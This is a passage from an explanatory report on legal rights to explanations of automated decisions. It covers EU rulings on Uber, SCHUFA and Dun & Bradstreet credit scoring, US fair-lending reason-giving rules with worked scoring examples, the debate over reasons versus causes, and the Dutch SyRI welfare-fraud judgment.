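In a separate case, which began with a complaint on behalf of more than 170 French drivers, the Dutch data-protection authority imposed a much larger fine on Uber on 17 August 2026, almost €825 million for incidents between 2018 and 2022. According to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French data-protection authority, the decision covers temporary suspensions for suspected fraud and both temporary and permanent deactivations for low customer ratings. The Dutch authority found that no human was involved in any of these decisions. It also found that Uber had told drivers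 too little about its automated decisions, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, which adds that the violations have stopped.

Uber has appealed. It says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivations (Reuters, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, 2026).

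A fine of this size gives companies a strong reason to involve a person in the decision. If that person investigates properly, drivers are better protected. But the decision then falls outside Article 22 and, on the Amsterdam court's reading, drivers lose their right to an explanation of what the software contributed.

### When a credit score is a decision

Uber both ran the software and closed the accounts, but in consumer lending one company often calculates the score and another refuses the loan. The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) concerned the gap in legal protection that this can leave. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, referred to in the judgment as OQ, after SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, gave it negative information about her. OQ asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held about her and to erase entries she considered wrong.

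SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms. It refused to disclose the factors and their weights, which it regarded as trade secrets, and said that the companies it supplied made the decisions. The data-protection commissioner of the state of Hesse declined to intervene. OQ took the matter to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU how to interpret Article 22.

If the CJEU had accepted SCHUFA's last point, OQ might have had no one to ask. SCHUFA would have owed her no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the lender could not have given her one because it generally would not know how SCHUFA had reached the score. The CJEU avoided this result by treating the score itself as the decision. It reasoned in three steps:

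1. The word "decision" in Article 22 is broad enough to include calculating the probability that someone will pay.
2. SCHUFA calculated that probability automatically.
3. The result affected OQ significantly because lenders "draw strongly" on it. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases where the score is too low.

Such scoring is therefore unlawful unless one of the exceptions in Article 22 applies. The CJEU did not itself declare SCHUFA's scoring illegal. One possible exception was authorization by German law, but the Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that it applied, because the statute regulated the use of scores, not their calculation.

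The ruling could also help the woman refused housing benefit, although a caseworker signed her letter. If the city's caseworkers almost always refuse applicants with high risk scores, she could argue that the score was the real decision. To prove it, she would need information from the city about what happened to other applicants.

### The €10 phone contract

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) began when a mobile phone company refused a contract to a customer, whom the judgment calls CK, because a credit-assessment company, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, had automatically rated her as not creditworthy enough. Austria's data-protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. Dun & Bradstreet went to court, claiming that trade secrecy entitled it to tell her nothing more, and lost in October 2019, long before the case reached the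 CJEU.

After the judgment, Dun & Bradstreet added nothing to what it had already told CK, which was that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, decided that the company had done enough. When CK challenged that decision, the Vienna Administrative Court noticed that the score disclosed to her indicated very good credit, even though the assessment behind the refusal was that she could not be relied on to pay €10 a month. The court saw clear indications that the company had given her false information.

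The Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what information CK would need. The expert said she would need the data about her that went into the score, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert said the company should also give her a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. The court then asked the CJEU how much of this the law required.

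The CJEU held that Article 15 gives a person "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process works and of the result it produced for her. Like Selbst and Powles, the court relied mainly on the right's purpose, since people cannot properly use their right to contest automated decisions without understanding the reasons for them. The company must therefore explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, concisely and intelligibly, so that she can understand which of her data it used. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must be able to understand how it used them.

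Handing over the algorithm is therefore not enough. A statistician could use the formula to recalculate CK's score and still might not know which entry to dispute. The CJEU also ruled out a detailed description of every step, because it would be neither concise nor intelligible. But a company cannot refuse to explain because its system is too complex. A phone company that used a language model to decide on contracts would owe its customers the same explanation, even if no one could reliably establish how the model had used their data.

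The CJEU suggested that the Vienna court could accept a statement of how far the result would have changed if the data had been different. This is close to the counterfactual explanation that Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017. Such a statement suits CK's purpose because it is short and connects her data to the outcome. For example, if she learned that she would have passed at another address, she could check whether the company had her address right, or object to being judged by it. But many such statements can be true at once, and Dun & Bradstreet could choose one that mentions only her age, which may be of little use to her. The CJEU did not say who should choose the statements or how many to give.

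The words "actually applied" in effect make faithfulness a legal requirement, and Dun & Bradstreet's reply shows why one is needed. "Equal weighting" was brief and easy to understand, but it apparently did not describe the assessment that led to the refusal. The CJEU held that CK is entitled to the credit profile behind the refusal. If that profile differs from the score she received, the company must explain the procedure that produced the profile. However, the court set no test for whether an explanation is faithful, so a judge who looked only at clarity might accept a list of factors from LIME or SHAP.

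Checking an explanation may also require information that CK isn't allowed to see, such as trade secrets or other people's scores. A company that claims protection for such information must give it to the data-protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law normally denied access that would compromise a trade secret, but the CJEU held that such a general rule is incompatible with the GDPR. A company therefore can't decide alone what to keep secret, but a customer may have to go to court, and perhaps rely on an expert, to find out whether a plausible explanation is true.

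The CJEU interprets EU law but leaves the national court to decide the dispute, so CK's case went back to Vienna. By then, more than five years had passed since she won the first judgment.

### SCHUFA's twelve criteria

SCHUFA has since adopted a score that is much easier to explain. SCHUFA holds data on about 68 million people, nearly the whole adult population of Germany, and companies check its scores when someone opens a bank account or signs a phone contract. The new score started on 17 March 2026, according to the bank BBVA's customer guide, *The new SCHUFA score*. It uses twelve criteria. The only figure found for the old score is 250 variables, and it comes from a weak source, Profee's company blog post *SCHUFA 2026 update*.

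SCHUFA gives a person points for each criterion and adds them up, on a scale from 100 to 999:

$$\text{score}=p_1(x_1)+p_2(x_2)+\dots+p_{12}(x_{12})$$

Here $x_k$ is what SCHUFA has recorded about the person under criterion $k$, and $p_k(x_k)$ is the number of points it gives for that record. Expatica's *Credit score in Germany* lists criteria including payment defaults, the age of a person's oldest bank account and credit card, the time spent at the current address, and recent inquiries for financial products. A person with no payment defaults can get up to 264 points for that criterion. Biallo (2026) reports that, according to SCHUFA, age, origin, sex and name are not criteria.

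This is an inherently interpretable model of the kind Cynthia Rudin recommends. A person who knows the points tables can work out her own counterfactuals, because a change under one criterion doesn't alter the points for the others. If she lost 30 points for a recent move, her score would have been 30 points higher without it.

The evidence does not establish that the courts caused this change. SCHUFA says it made the change because its previous scores dated from 2016, consumers now behave differently, and people want transparency and control over their data. It was also running a transparency campaign well before the CJEU ruled. In October 2022, Basic Thinking's *Score-Simulator* (2022) described a new SCHUFA tool for explaining scores and criticised it as superficial. Litigation could still have contributed, since OQ had complained in 2018 and the Wiesbaden court had referred her case to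 the CJEU in 2021.

SCHUFA says that individuals and companies now see the same score for the first time, but most of its business customers had not switched to the new score by mid-2026. By SCHUFA's own figures, about 25% of the companies that had used its older industry-specific scores were using the new one, including eight of its 100 largest score customers. It expected this to rise to about 50%, including 25 of the 100 largest, by the end of the year. SCHUFA has allowed until the end of 2028 for the switch because banks generally have to notify their supervisor and get its approval first.

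Until then, a person may look up her new score and understand every point in it, but a company may still refuse her based on one of the old scores. The points table would accurately explain a score that the company had not used. CK had a similar problem, because the score she saw was apparently not the result that led to her refusal.

*Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the German consumer federation vzbv, examines how people experienced the change, using complaints that local consumer centers recorded between March and May 2026. The report cannot show how common the problems are, because the centers selected particularly striking cases and satisfied people had no reason to complain.

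Some complainants could not understand how SCHUFA had calculated their scores. A rating could fall from "excellent" to "acceptable" although the person's finances had not changed, and those who asked why sometimes received only a general description of the method, or no answer. Part of the confusion came from comparing old scores with new ones, which were calculated with a different formula. The points table explains only the current score, so it does not show why a person did better under the old formula.

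Other complainants understood the criteria but thought them unfair. One man with more than €300,000 available and no debts objected to a score of 695. Others had lost points for moving home or switching to cheaper providers. A complainant in Hesse asked what his home had to do with his finances. A 22-year-old argued that SCHUFA was treating the ordinary circumstances of youth as risk factors. Age is not a criterion, but the length of time a person has had a credit card is, and young people are unlikely to have had one for 15 years.

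These complaints count partly in favor of the new score. People can object to a rule about moving only if they know it exists, and most could not have objected while SCHUFA kept its criteria secret. But knowing the rule does not let them change it or get an individual exception. When one person tried to correct the recorded length of time at an address, SCHUFA required an official certificate that cost money, and it did not say where the wrong information had come from. Edwards and Veale's doubt applies here even though the model is simple and its explanation is correct.

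### Changes to the law

Germany has added new scoring rules to section 37a of its Federal Data Protection Act, which take effect in November 2026. vzbv calls them the country's first comprehensive statutory basis for scoring, with more specific requirements on transparency and on the data companies may use. The Wiesbaden court had doubted that the earlier statute provided such a basis. vzbv still questions whether the new rules will reliably cover every score one company buys from another, and wants a procedure for hardship cases.

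In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital law. The new wording would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which organizations may make them. At present, a customer can argue that an automated decision is not "necessary" for a contract if an employee could have made it instead. The proposal would rule out that argument, so a phone company could leave its credit checks entirely to software even if it had staff who could do them.

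The proposal would make it easier to automate decisions but would keep the duty in Article 15 to explain them. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, left the change to Article 22 out of its draft. The Commission's wording can become law only if the Council and the European Parliament both agree to it. Until then, the present Article 22 applies as the CJEU has interpreted it.

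## A refused loan in the United States and the difference between reasons and causes

In Europe, it took years of litigation to establish that a refused customer has a right to an explanation. Lenders in the United States have had an express duty to give reasons for a refusal since 1976, when Congress added it to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a law against discrimination in lending. The duty applies whether a loan officer, a points table or a neural network made the decision, so a lender can't avoid the duty by involving an employee. Under the Amsterdam court's reading of the GDPR, a company can avoid having to explain a decision that way.

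### What a lender must tell a refused applicant

Regulation B, which implements ECOA, gives a lender 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. A lender that refuses must state its reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The same duty applies when a lender closes an existing account, worsens its terms or refuses to raise its credit limit.

The statement must be specific and give the principal reasons for the decision. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that administers the regulation, explains in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that a lender can't simply say that the applicant's score was too low or that the application didn't meet its internal standards.

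The official commentary on these rules, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If a loan officer decided, the reasons must relate to what the officer actually reviewed in the applicant's record. If the lender used both a score and an officer, the reasons must come from the stage that the applicant failed. If the score was borderline and an officer then reviewed the application and refused it, the reasons must come from both stages.

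The commentary also says that the lender doesn't have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a letter may say "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The regulation doesn't specify how many reasons to give, but the commentary advises that giving more than four is unlikely to help.

A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a lender that relied on a credit score to disclose the score and the main factors that lowered it. Disclosing those factors does not satisfy ECOA, and neither does saying that the lender used a credit report. OQ's lender in Germany generally would not have known how SCHUFA reached her score, but a US lender must give the applicant specific reasons even when another company supplied the information.

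Congress intended the notices to discourage discrimination by making lenders explain their decisions, and to help applicants correct mistakes or improve their credit. It also expected the notices to increase competition among lenders. A notice may serve one of these purposes but not another, depending on how the lender chooses the reasons.

### Choosing the principal reasons

The commentary describes two methods for choosing reasons when a decision rests on a score. Both compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for a group of other applicants, and the lender gives as reasons the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below that average. In one method the group is all applicants, and in the other it is applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark. A lender may use either method, or any other that gives substantially similar results.

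Suppose a lender requires 400 points and uses this formula:

$$\text{score}=300+4I-5D+10H$$

$I$ is yearly income in thousands of dollars, $D$ is the percentage of income that goes on debt payments, and $H$ is the number of years of credit history. A man who earns $40,000, spends 40% of it on debt and has two years of credit history scores 300 + 160 − 200 + 20 = 280, which is 120 points too low. His shortfall on factor $k$ is

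$$s_k=w_k\,(r_k-x_k)$$

where $w_k$ is the factor's weight in the formula (−5 for debt), $r_k$ is the average for the comparison group and $x_k$ is his own figure. On average, all applicants have an income of 50, a debt ratio of 30 and 10 years of history. Those who barely passed have averages of 62, 34 and 3.

| Compared with | Income | Debt ratio | Credit history | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
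| All applicants | 4 × 10 = 40 | 5 × 10 = 50 | 10 × 8 = 80 | Short credit history |
| Applicants who barely passed | 4 × 22 = 88 | 5 × 6 = 30 | 10 × 1 = 10 | Low income |

Both answers are correct. Compared with applicants in general, the man loses the most points for his short credit history. But the people who barely passed had only three years of history on average, and he differs from them mainly in income. For a formula this simple, SHAP with all applicants as its reference population would give the same figures as the first method, apart from the sign.

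Changing the comparison group shifts each type of shortfall by the same amount for every applicant. Switching from all applicants to those who barely passed adds 4 × (62 − 50) = 48 points to everyone's income shortfall. It takes 20 points off everyone's debt shortfall and 70 off everyone's history shortfall. A lender could therefore change the main reason it gives to thousands of people without changing any of its decisions.

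A counterfactual explanation gives a third set of answers. The man would have gained the missing 120 points if he had earned $30,000 more, if his debt ratio had been 24 percentage points lower, or if he had had 12 more years of credit history. Debt may be the only one he can change soon, yet neither of the commentary's methods ranks it first. Paying off a car loan that costs him $800 a month would cut his debt payments from $16,000 a year to $6,400, or 16% of his income, and he would pass.

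Even these figures can mislead, because they change one input and hold the others fixed. If the man's income rose while his debt payments stayed at $16,000, his debt ratio would also fall, and he would pass at about $56,000. Under the formula, he would need $30,000 more if his debt ratio stayed the same, but in practice a raise of about $16,000 would be enough.

With only three factors, the lender could list them all. But a list of four leaves out most of a model's 100 inputs, so the choice of method can determine whether the applicant ever hears about a factor. This matters if the lender's records are wrong, for example because they omit an old account that gave the man 14 years of credit history. A letter that named credit history would prompt him to check the records, and the correction would get him the loan, but if the letter named only income, he might look for a better-paid job instead.

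### Complex models and the consumer bureau's circulars

Both of the commentary's methods assume that the model awards points for each factor separately. In a neural network, the effect of a person's income may depend on every other input, so there is no separate income score to compare with an average. The lender has to construct such a score with a post-hoc method such as SHAP, and then has difficulty showing that the results are "substantially similar" to those of the commentary's methods, because it cannot apply those methods directly to the network.

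The 2022 circular addressed lenders whose models were too complex for them to identify the specific reasons for a refusal. The CFPB said that these lenders are not exempt and can't use their failure to understand their own methods as a defense. A lender may not use a complex model if doing so prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons. The French Constitutional Council took a similar approach to algorithms that an authority can't explain, but the French rule covers only fully automated public decisions.

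According to a footnote in the circular, post-hoc explanations only approximate the model, so a lender must be able to validate their accuracy, which may be impossible for less interpretable models. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, go further and argue that explainable AI is of very little value to legislators who want transparency. They prefer interpretable models where appropriate, and accept that they may be less accurate. Rudin's results suggest that for ordinary lending data, which come in tables, the loss of accuracy would often be small or nonexistent.

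The following year, the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) addressed reasons that are too vague. Regulation B comes with sample forms that list common reasons for refusal. The CFPB said that a lender breaks the law by ticking the closest reason if it doesn't describe the factor the lender actually used. In its example, a model refuses an applicant because of her profession. A letter citing "insufficient projected income" would probably be unlawful, even if the lender believed that her profession was broadly related to her future earnings.

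The circular applied the same standard to existing customers. A lender that cuts a customer's credit limit because of where she shops would probably have to give more detail than "purchasing history", such as the type of business or goods. From "purchasing history" alone, she can't guess that visits to a pawn shop lowered her limit. The CFPB reasoned that detail matters more when the factor is surprising, because the lender does not have to explain how the factor relates to the decision.

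The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with 65 other guidance documents. CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) gives three grounds: the agency now wants to issue guidance only where it is necessary and reduces the burden on companies, it is cutting back enforcement, and it does not believe that anyone's reliance on the guidance is a reason to keep it. The notice says the withdrawal is "not necessarily final". The National Consumer Law Center, a US advocacy group, observes in its summary that the notice does not dispute the content or conclusions of any of the documents. By July 2026, the CFPB web page for the 2023 circular said only that its content had been archived.

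The withdrawal left the legal duty in place. The circulars imposed no legal requirements, and most of their content came from ECOA, Regulation B and the commentary. In August 2026, the commentary still required accurate reasons and offered both methods of choosing them. But lenders and applicants lost the agency's view of how the rules apply to AI, including the example about professions and the warning about post-hoc explanations.

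Enforcement has weakened more than the law. The CFPB said it would limit its enforcement to what statutes require and would not prioritize cases against companies that departed from the withdrawn guidance. According to American Banker's *Fed's Barr*, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said the agency's effective shutdown left large banks and nonbank lenders with no federal body monitoring their compliance with consumer law. State attorneys general can still enforce federal consumer finance law, so a lender that gives inaccurate reasons takes a legal risk, though probably a smaller one than in 2023.

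From 1 January 2027, Colorado will also require banks to disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, show a refused customer all the data the AI used, and provide a way to correct errors (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*). The state's rules extend to loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). The man in the example would see the figures 40, 40 and 2, and could spot a missing account whatever reason the letter gave. But without the weights or the pass mark, he couldn't tell whether correcting the error would get him the loan.

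### Reasons and causes

Reason-giving means stating the grounds offered to justify a decision, so that the person affected can contest them. Causal attribution means identifying which factors produced the decision and how much each contributed, whether or not they justify it.

A factor can cause a refusal without justifying it. Suppose a lender's model rejects applicants with old cars because such people defaulted more often in its training data. The car's age caused the refusal, but the lender would still have to show that it was a fair ground for refusing anyone. A factor can also justify a refusal without having caused it. Suppose a loan officer turns a man away because of his accent but writes that his income is below the bank's limit. If his income is below the limit, the officer has given an acceptable ground that played no part in the decision.

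ECOA's duty to notify mainly requires lenders to disclose causes, although the act calls them "reasons". In the commentary's example, a lender must disclose "age of automobile" if that was an actual reason, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. The lender doesn't have to defend the factor in the letter. An officer who refused a loan because he disliked the applicant's accent, but cited the income limit, would break the rule, since income was not the factor he actually considered.

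This emphasis on causes makes sense because applicants generally have no right to a loan. If the man proves that he has 14 years of credit history, the lender may still refuse him on another lawful ground. His proof helps him only if credit history affected the result. An applicant for housing benefit is in a stronger position, because the law sets conditions under which the city must pay. If the city's stated ground is false and she meets the conditions, she should win her appeal even if something else caused the refusal. Public authorities may also have to justify their decisions, as they do under the Dutch duty to state reasons.

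Frederick Schauer pointed out in *Giving Reasons* (1995) that a reason is normally more general than the decision it supports. If a judge says that a contract is void because one party was a child, her reason applies to every contract with a child. She has therefore committed herself, at least provisionally, to deciding similar cases the same way. People can hold her to that commitment or argue that the reason does not hold in general.

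A lender that cites "length of credit history" in its letter makes no such commitment. Someone else with two years of history and the same 40% debt ratio would pass with an income of $70,000, since 300 + 280 − 200 + 20 = 400. The man couldn't accuse the lender of inconsistency, because it told him only that this factor had lost him points, not that two years was too short. Disclosing the full formula would commit the lender to a general rule, but neither ECOA nor the CJEU's ruling in CK's case requires a company to give applicants its formula.

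Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, explain why describing the rule may still leave people dissatisfied. They distinguish two problems that critics of algorithms often treat as one. A model is inscrutable if it has the kind of opacity that Burrell traced to complexity. It is nonintuitive if people can understand its rules but can't see why those rules make sense. The age-of-automobile rule is easy to understand but nonintuitive. Simpler models and post-hoc methods help mainly with inscrutability, and according to Selbst and Barocas, so do ECOA and the GDPR.

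People often use intuition to judge from an explanation whether a decision was fair. If a refusal letter lists missed payments, the applicant can supply the justification herself, since people who have missed payments before seem likely to miss them again. If it lists the brand of her phone, she can't tell by intuition whether the rule is an accident of the data, a stand-in for her race or income, or a real pattern that nobody had noticed. Selbst and Barocas point out that lenders value machine learning partly because it finds real patterns that people have missed, so lenders can't dismiss every strange rule as a mistake.

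Selbst and Barocas therefore want developers to document how they built the model, including the options they rejected and the constraints they worked under. A reviewer could then ask why the lender included phone brand and whether it tried a model without it. The record might also show why the lender chose this model over others in Rudin's Rashomon set. But such a record would be evidence that the developers took care, which is weaker than proof that the rule is fair, and a company could write one mainly to protect itself.

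US law has also demanded justification more directly. Regulation B long prohibited lending practices that had discriminatory effects and no legitimate business justification, a form of liability known as disparate impact. Under that rule, a lender could have to justify a credit-history requirement that excluded far more members of one ethnic group than of another. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) describes a lawsuit that two organizations filed on 29 October 2026 against the CFPB's changes to the regulation, one of which reverses this prohibition. The lawsuit doesn't concern the duty to give reasons, so if the changes stand, a refused applicant will still learn that credit history counted against her, but Regulation B will no longer require the lender to justify a neutral rule because of its effects on her group.

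In *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017), Finale Doshi-Velez, Mason Kortz and colleagues found that the law already requires explanations from human decision-makers, usually if a decision affects someone else, discovering an error would have some benefit, and there is some reason to suspect one. The explanation should answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a particular factor would have changed the result, and why two similar cases had different results.

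These are all causal questions, which can be addressed by running the model on altered inputs, without tracing its internal calculation. Doshi-Velez and colleagues therefore thought the law's demands were often technically feasible. The loan example supports this, since all three questions can be answered exactly from the formula, although the answer to the first still depends on the comparison group.

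Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022) bases a right to explanation on people's interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy, the ability to represent one's own interests to an institution that has power over one's life. People need to know the rules before a decision so that they can plan, and they need to know afterwards how the institution applied the rules so that they can hold it to account. Vredenburgh concludes that they are entitled to causal explanations of how the rules produced the outcome and to normative explanations of what justifies the rules.

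The loan applicant would get neither in full. He would learn the name of a factor but have to guess how much it counted, what level would have been enough, and why the lender uses it. Vredenburgh's account is most persuasive for institutions that people can't realistically avoid, such as tax offices and courts. A borrower can usually try another bank, but that helps less if most banks use the same credit-scoring company, as the Wiesbaden court's finding about SCHUFA suggests.

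### Whether people meet the same standard

A lender could object, echoing Lipton's remarks about human opacity, that a loan officer wouldn't satisfy these demands either. John Zerilli and colleagues developed this objection in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019). An official explains a decision by citing facts, aims and rules, and nobody asks what her neurons were doing. Zerilli and colleagues argue that critics apply a double standard when they want access to an algorithm's internal workings, and that algorithms should provide the same kind of practical reasons that people accept from one another.

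Psychologists have good evidence that people can be wrong about why they chose something. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. They explained their choices by qualities of the stockings, and when asked directly, nearly all of them denied that position had made any difference. In the 1930s, Jerome Frank and other legal realists had similarly argued that judges often reach a conclusion first and look for the legal grounds afterwards.

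Lawyers reply to Frank that a judgment doesn't depend on the judge's psychology. An appeal court asks whether the stated grounds are true and whether they support the result. If they do, the result stands, even if the judge first reached it on a hunch. Unfaithful reasons can therefore be tolerable in a court, but this argument doesn't apply to the loan. A court has to reach the result that the law requires, so other people can test the stated grounds against the law. No such standard determines who should get a loan. If the letter misstates the cause, the applicant may spend years building a credit history that would not have changed the outcome.

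The complaint about a double standard also doesn't fit ECOA, which holds loan officers and scoring systems to the same standard. The commentary requires the stated reasons to match what the officer actually considered or what the system actually scored. In practice, officers may often fall short of this without anyone finding out, because the only evidence may be their own account and a note in the file.

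A scoring model is much easier to test than an officer. An inspector can run it on the same application a thousand times, change one entry at a time and compare the results with the letter. An officer who reviews the same application twice may remember the first decision or want to appear consistent. One argument for checking models more strictly is that testing them takes less work, and officers can't be tested in the same way. Doshi-Velez and colleagues recommended holding AI to a similar standard to humans for the time being, but they expected that the appropriate standard might change with the technology.

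A second argument is that a model's faults can affect more people than an officer's. An officer with a prejudice against people who have moved recently may harm hundreds of applicants, but other officers may not share it. A model with the same fault applies it to every applicant to the bank, and other banks may have bought the same model. In *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making* (2022), Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied to Zerilli and colleagues that algorithms should, in some situations, meet a higher standard of transparency than people.

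People can also question a human's reasons in ways that a list of factors doesn't allow. The man can ask an officer how many years of credit history would have been enough, and whether 15 years of paying rent on time counts. The officer may describe her own thinking badly, but she can consider a new argument, refer the case to a manager and be held to a promise. When software reports "length of credit history", the lender isn't committed to anything further. The lender could make up for this by stating a threshold and having an employee with the power to change the result hear objections, but ECOA doesn't require either step.

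Zerilli and colleagues are right that an applicant rarely needs the full computation, and the CJEU took the same view in CK's case. Their argument is weaker on how an institution produces the practical reasons it gives. A language model can write a refusal letter that cites income and credit history, as a loan officer would, but the reasons it writes may differ from the computation that produced its answer. A lender that sent such a letter without testing it would be giving the applicant the kind of reasons a person would give, but under Regulation B it would still have to show that those were the factors it actually used.

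## The Dutch SyRI judgment and public registers of government algorithms

The duties to explain in the GDPR and US credit law apply once there is a decision about a person. Governments also use software earlier, to choose whom to investigate, and the people it picks may never receive a decision. The Dutch government did this with SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie), which searched linked public records for signs of benefit and tax fraud. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI had no binding effect, largely because neither the court nor the people in the records could find out how the system worked.

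### How SyRI picked people

Dutch agencies had linked such records for years before the law regulating SyRI took effect in 2014. In the Waterproof project, which began in 2005, officials used water consumption figures to check the living situation of people on social assistance in 65 municipalities. After the privacy regulator criticized the project, an investigation service set up a separate environment for linking records and called it the "black box".

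The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) describes how SyRI worked:

1. Two or more public bodies, such as a city and the tax administration, asked the Minister of Social Affairs to run SyRI for a particular project.
2. A data agency combined their files and replaced names, addresses and citizen numbers with codes.
3. The agency ran the coded records through a risk model and restored the identities of those the model flagged.
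4. Analysts at the ministry's inspectorate decided which of these people were worth investigating.
5. The minister sent the participating bodies a "risk report" on each person the analysts had selected.

The law allowed 17 categories of data, including people's work, taxes, fines, property, housing, education, pensions, debts, benefits and health insurance status. The court found it hard to imagine any type of personal data that would not qualify.

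No one was required to tell people that their records had gone into SyRI or that they were the subject of a risk report. The minister announced each project in the Government Gazette, and people could ask whether they were listed in the register of risk reports. People who didn't ask would learn of a report only if it led to an investigation, and not always then. A report could stay in the register for two years, and the police and prosecutors could request it.

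The State told the court that the model gave points for each risk indicator it found, with more points for rarer indicators, and flagged cases that reached a fixed threshold. In symbols, it flagged a case if

$$\sum_k p_k I_k \ge c$$

where $I_k$ is 1 if indicator $k$ is present and 0 if it is absent, $p_k$ is the number of points for that indicator, and $c$ is the threshold. The government had given only a few examples of indicators. One was a person who rented several lock-up garages in one neighborhood and registered multiple vehicles within a short time. Another was a bank balance that grew exponentially in a year.

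If this description was accurate, SyRI's model was inherently interpretable, and a clerk with the list of indicators and points could have worked out anyone's score by hand. But the State kept the indicators, the points and the threshold secret. It also described the model as "a simple decision tree", which is a different kind of model because it classifies cases through a series of tests and doesn't need to add up points.

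### A simple model that the court could not check

Several civil-society groups and two individuals sued the State, and a trade union federation joined them. They argued that SyRI used deep learning (training large neural networks) and trawled through the data of whole neighborhoods. The State denied this and said SyRI only compared existing facts to find discrepancies.

In paragraph 6.49, the court found that it could not assess whether the State's account of SyRI was correct, because the State had not disclosed the model or its indicators and had provided no other objectively verifiable information. The State said it withheld them because people who knew the indicators could adjust their behavior. The court assumed that SyRI did not use deep learning at the time, but noted that the law allowed its use.

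SyRI's opacity came from secrecy, one of the three sources of opacity that Burrell distinguished. The State could have answered the court's questions with documents it already had, without a better explanation method.

The court tested the law against Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. A government may interfere with private life only if the interference has a basis in law, serves a legitimate aim and is "necessary in a democratic society", which requires a fair balance between that aim and the intrusion. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate and pressing aim, but held that the law failed to strike that balance.

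The court mainly objected that no one could verify which facts justified a suspicion or how the inspectorate had validated its indicators, so people could hardly defend themselves against a risk report. Secrecy also prevented the court from ruling out discrimination. The State had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts, and the court saw a risk that the model would link fraud to low income or an immigration background. The inspectorate's analysts checked for wrongly flagged people, but the court considered this insufficient because their method was also secret.

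The court also objected that no independent body reviewed a project beforehand. Each agency judged only whether its own files were necessary, so nobody assessed the intrusion from combining all the agencies' files.

In paragraph 6.95 the court concluded that the law did not ensure the intrusion was always proportionate "without insight into the risk indicators and the risk model", or at least further safeguards to make up for the lack of it. A government might therefore be able to keep a model secret from the public if, for example, an independent inspector examined it, but the court did not say which safeguards would be enough.

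Appelman, Ó Fathaigh and van Hoboken (2021), in *Social Welfare, Risk Profiling and Fundamental Rights*, criticize part of this reasoning because it treats secrecy as a defect that safeguards can repair. They also argue that transparency is mostly a precondition for the more important question of whether the effect on people's lives is justified. If the State had published SyRI's indicators, it would still have had to defend searching the records of poor neighborhoods for suspects. The question was serious because, according to Dutch press reports they cite, SyRI had not uncovered a single case of fraud.

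The court held that a risk report significantly affects a person's private life, which resembles part of the test in Article 22 of the GDPR. But it did not decide whether a risk report meets the GDPR's definition of an automated decision, because it could settle the case under Article 8 of the Convention. People flagged by similar systems therefore cannot rely on this judgment to claim the explanation the GDPR attaches to automated decisions.

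The government did not appeal, and SyRI ended. The groups that won had also asked for the risk models used in two projects, but the court refused, saying that they could use a separate administrative procedure and that the State's defeat did not oblige it to disclose the models. The court did not allow the two individuals to bring claims, because they had no concrete evidence that SyRI had processed their data. Few people could have had such evidence, since the law did not require anyone to tell people that their data had been processed.

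### The duty to state reasons and the AERIUS rulings

Dutch authorities must prepare their decisions with due care and state the reasons for them. Verboeket and van den Brink explain in *Netherlands* (2026) that these duties in the General Administrative Law Act apply whether an official or a computer makes the decision. A citizen must be able to see which data the authority used and how those data relate to the result.

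However, the act defines a decision as a written act with legal effect, such as refusing a benefit. An authority's choice to use an algorithm is not a decision in this sense, so SyRI's opponents had to go to a civil court. By the same definition, the duty to state reasons would not apply to a risk report that only starts an investigation.

The leading rulings on how this duty applies to software concern nitrogen pollution. Farms and traffic emit nitrogen compounds that settle on nature reserves and harm plants adapted to poor soil. The AERIUS software calculates how much nitrogen a project will add to a reserve. Under a national nitrogen program, authorities used it to determine whether a farm needed a permit and whether a reserve had any room left for its emissions. In Raad van State (2017), the Council of State, the country's highest general administrative court, described this as partly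 automated decision-making.

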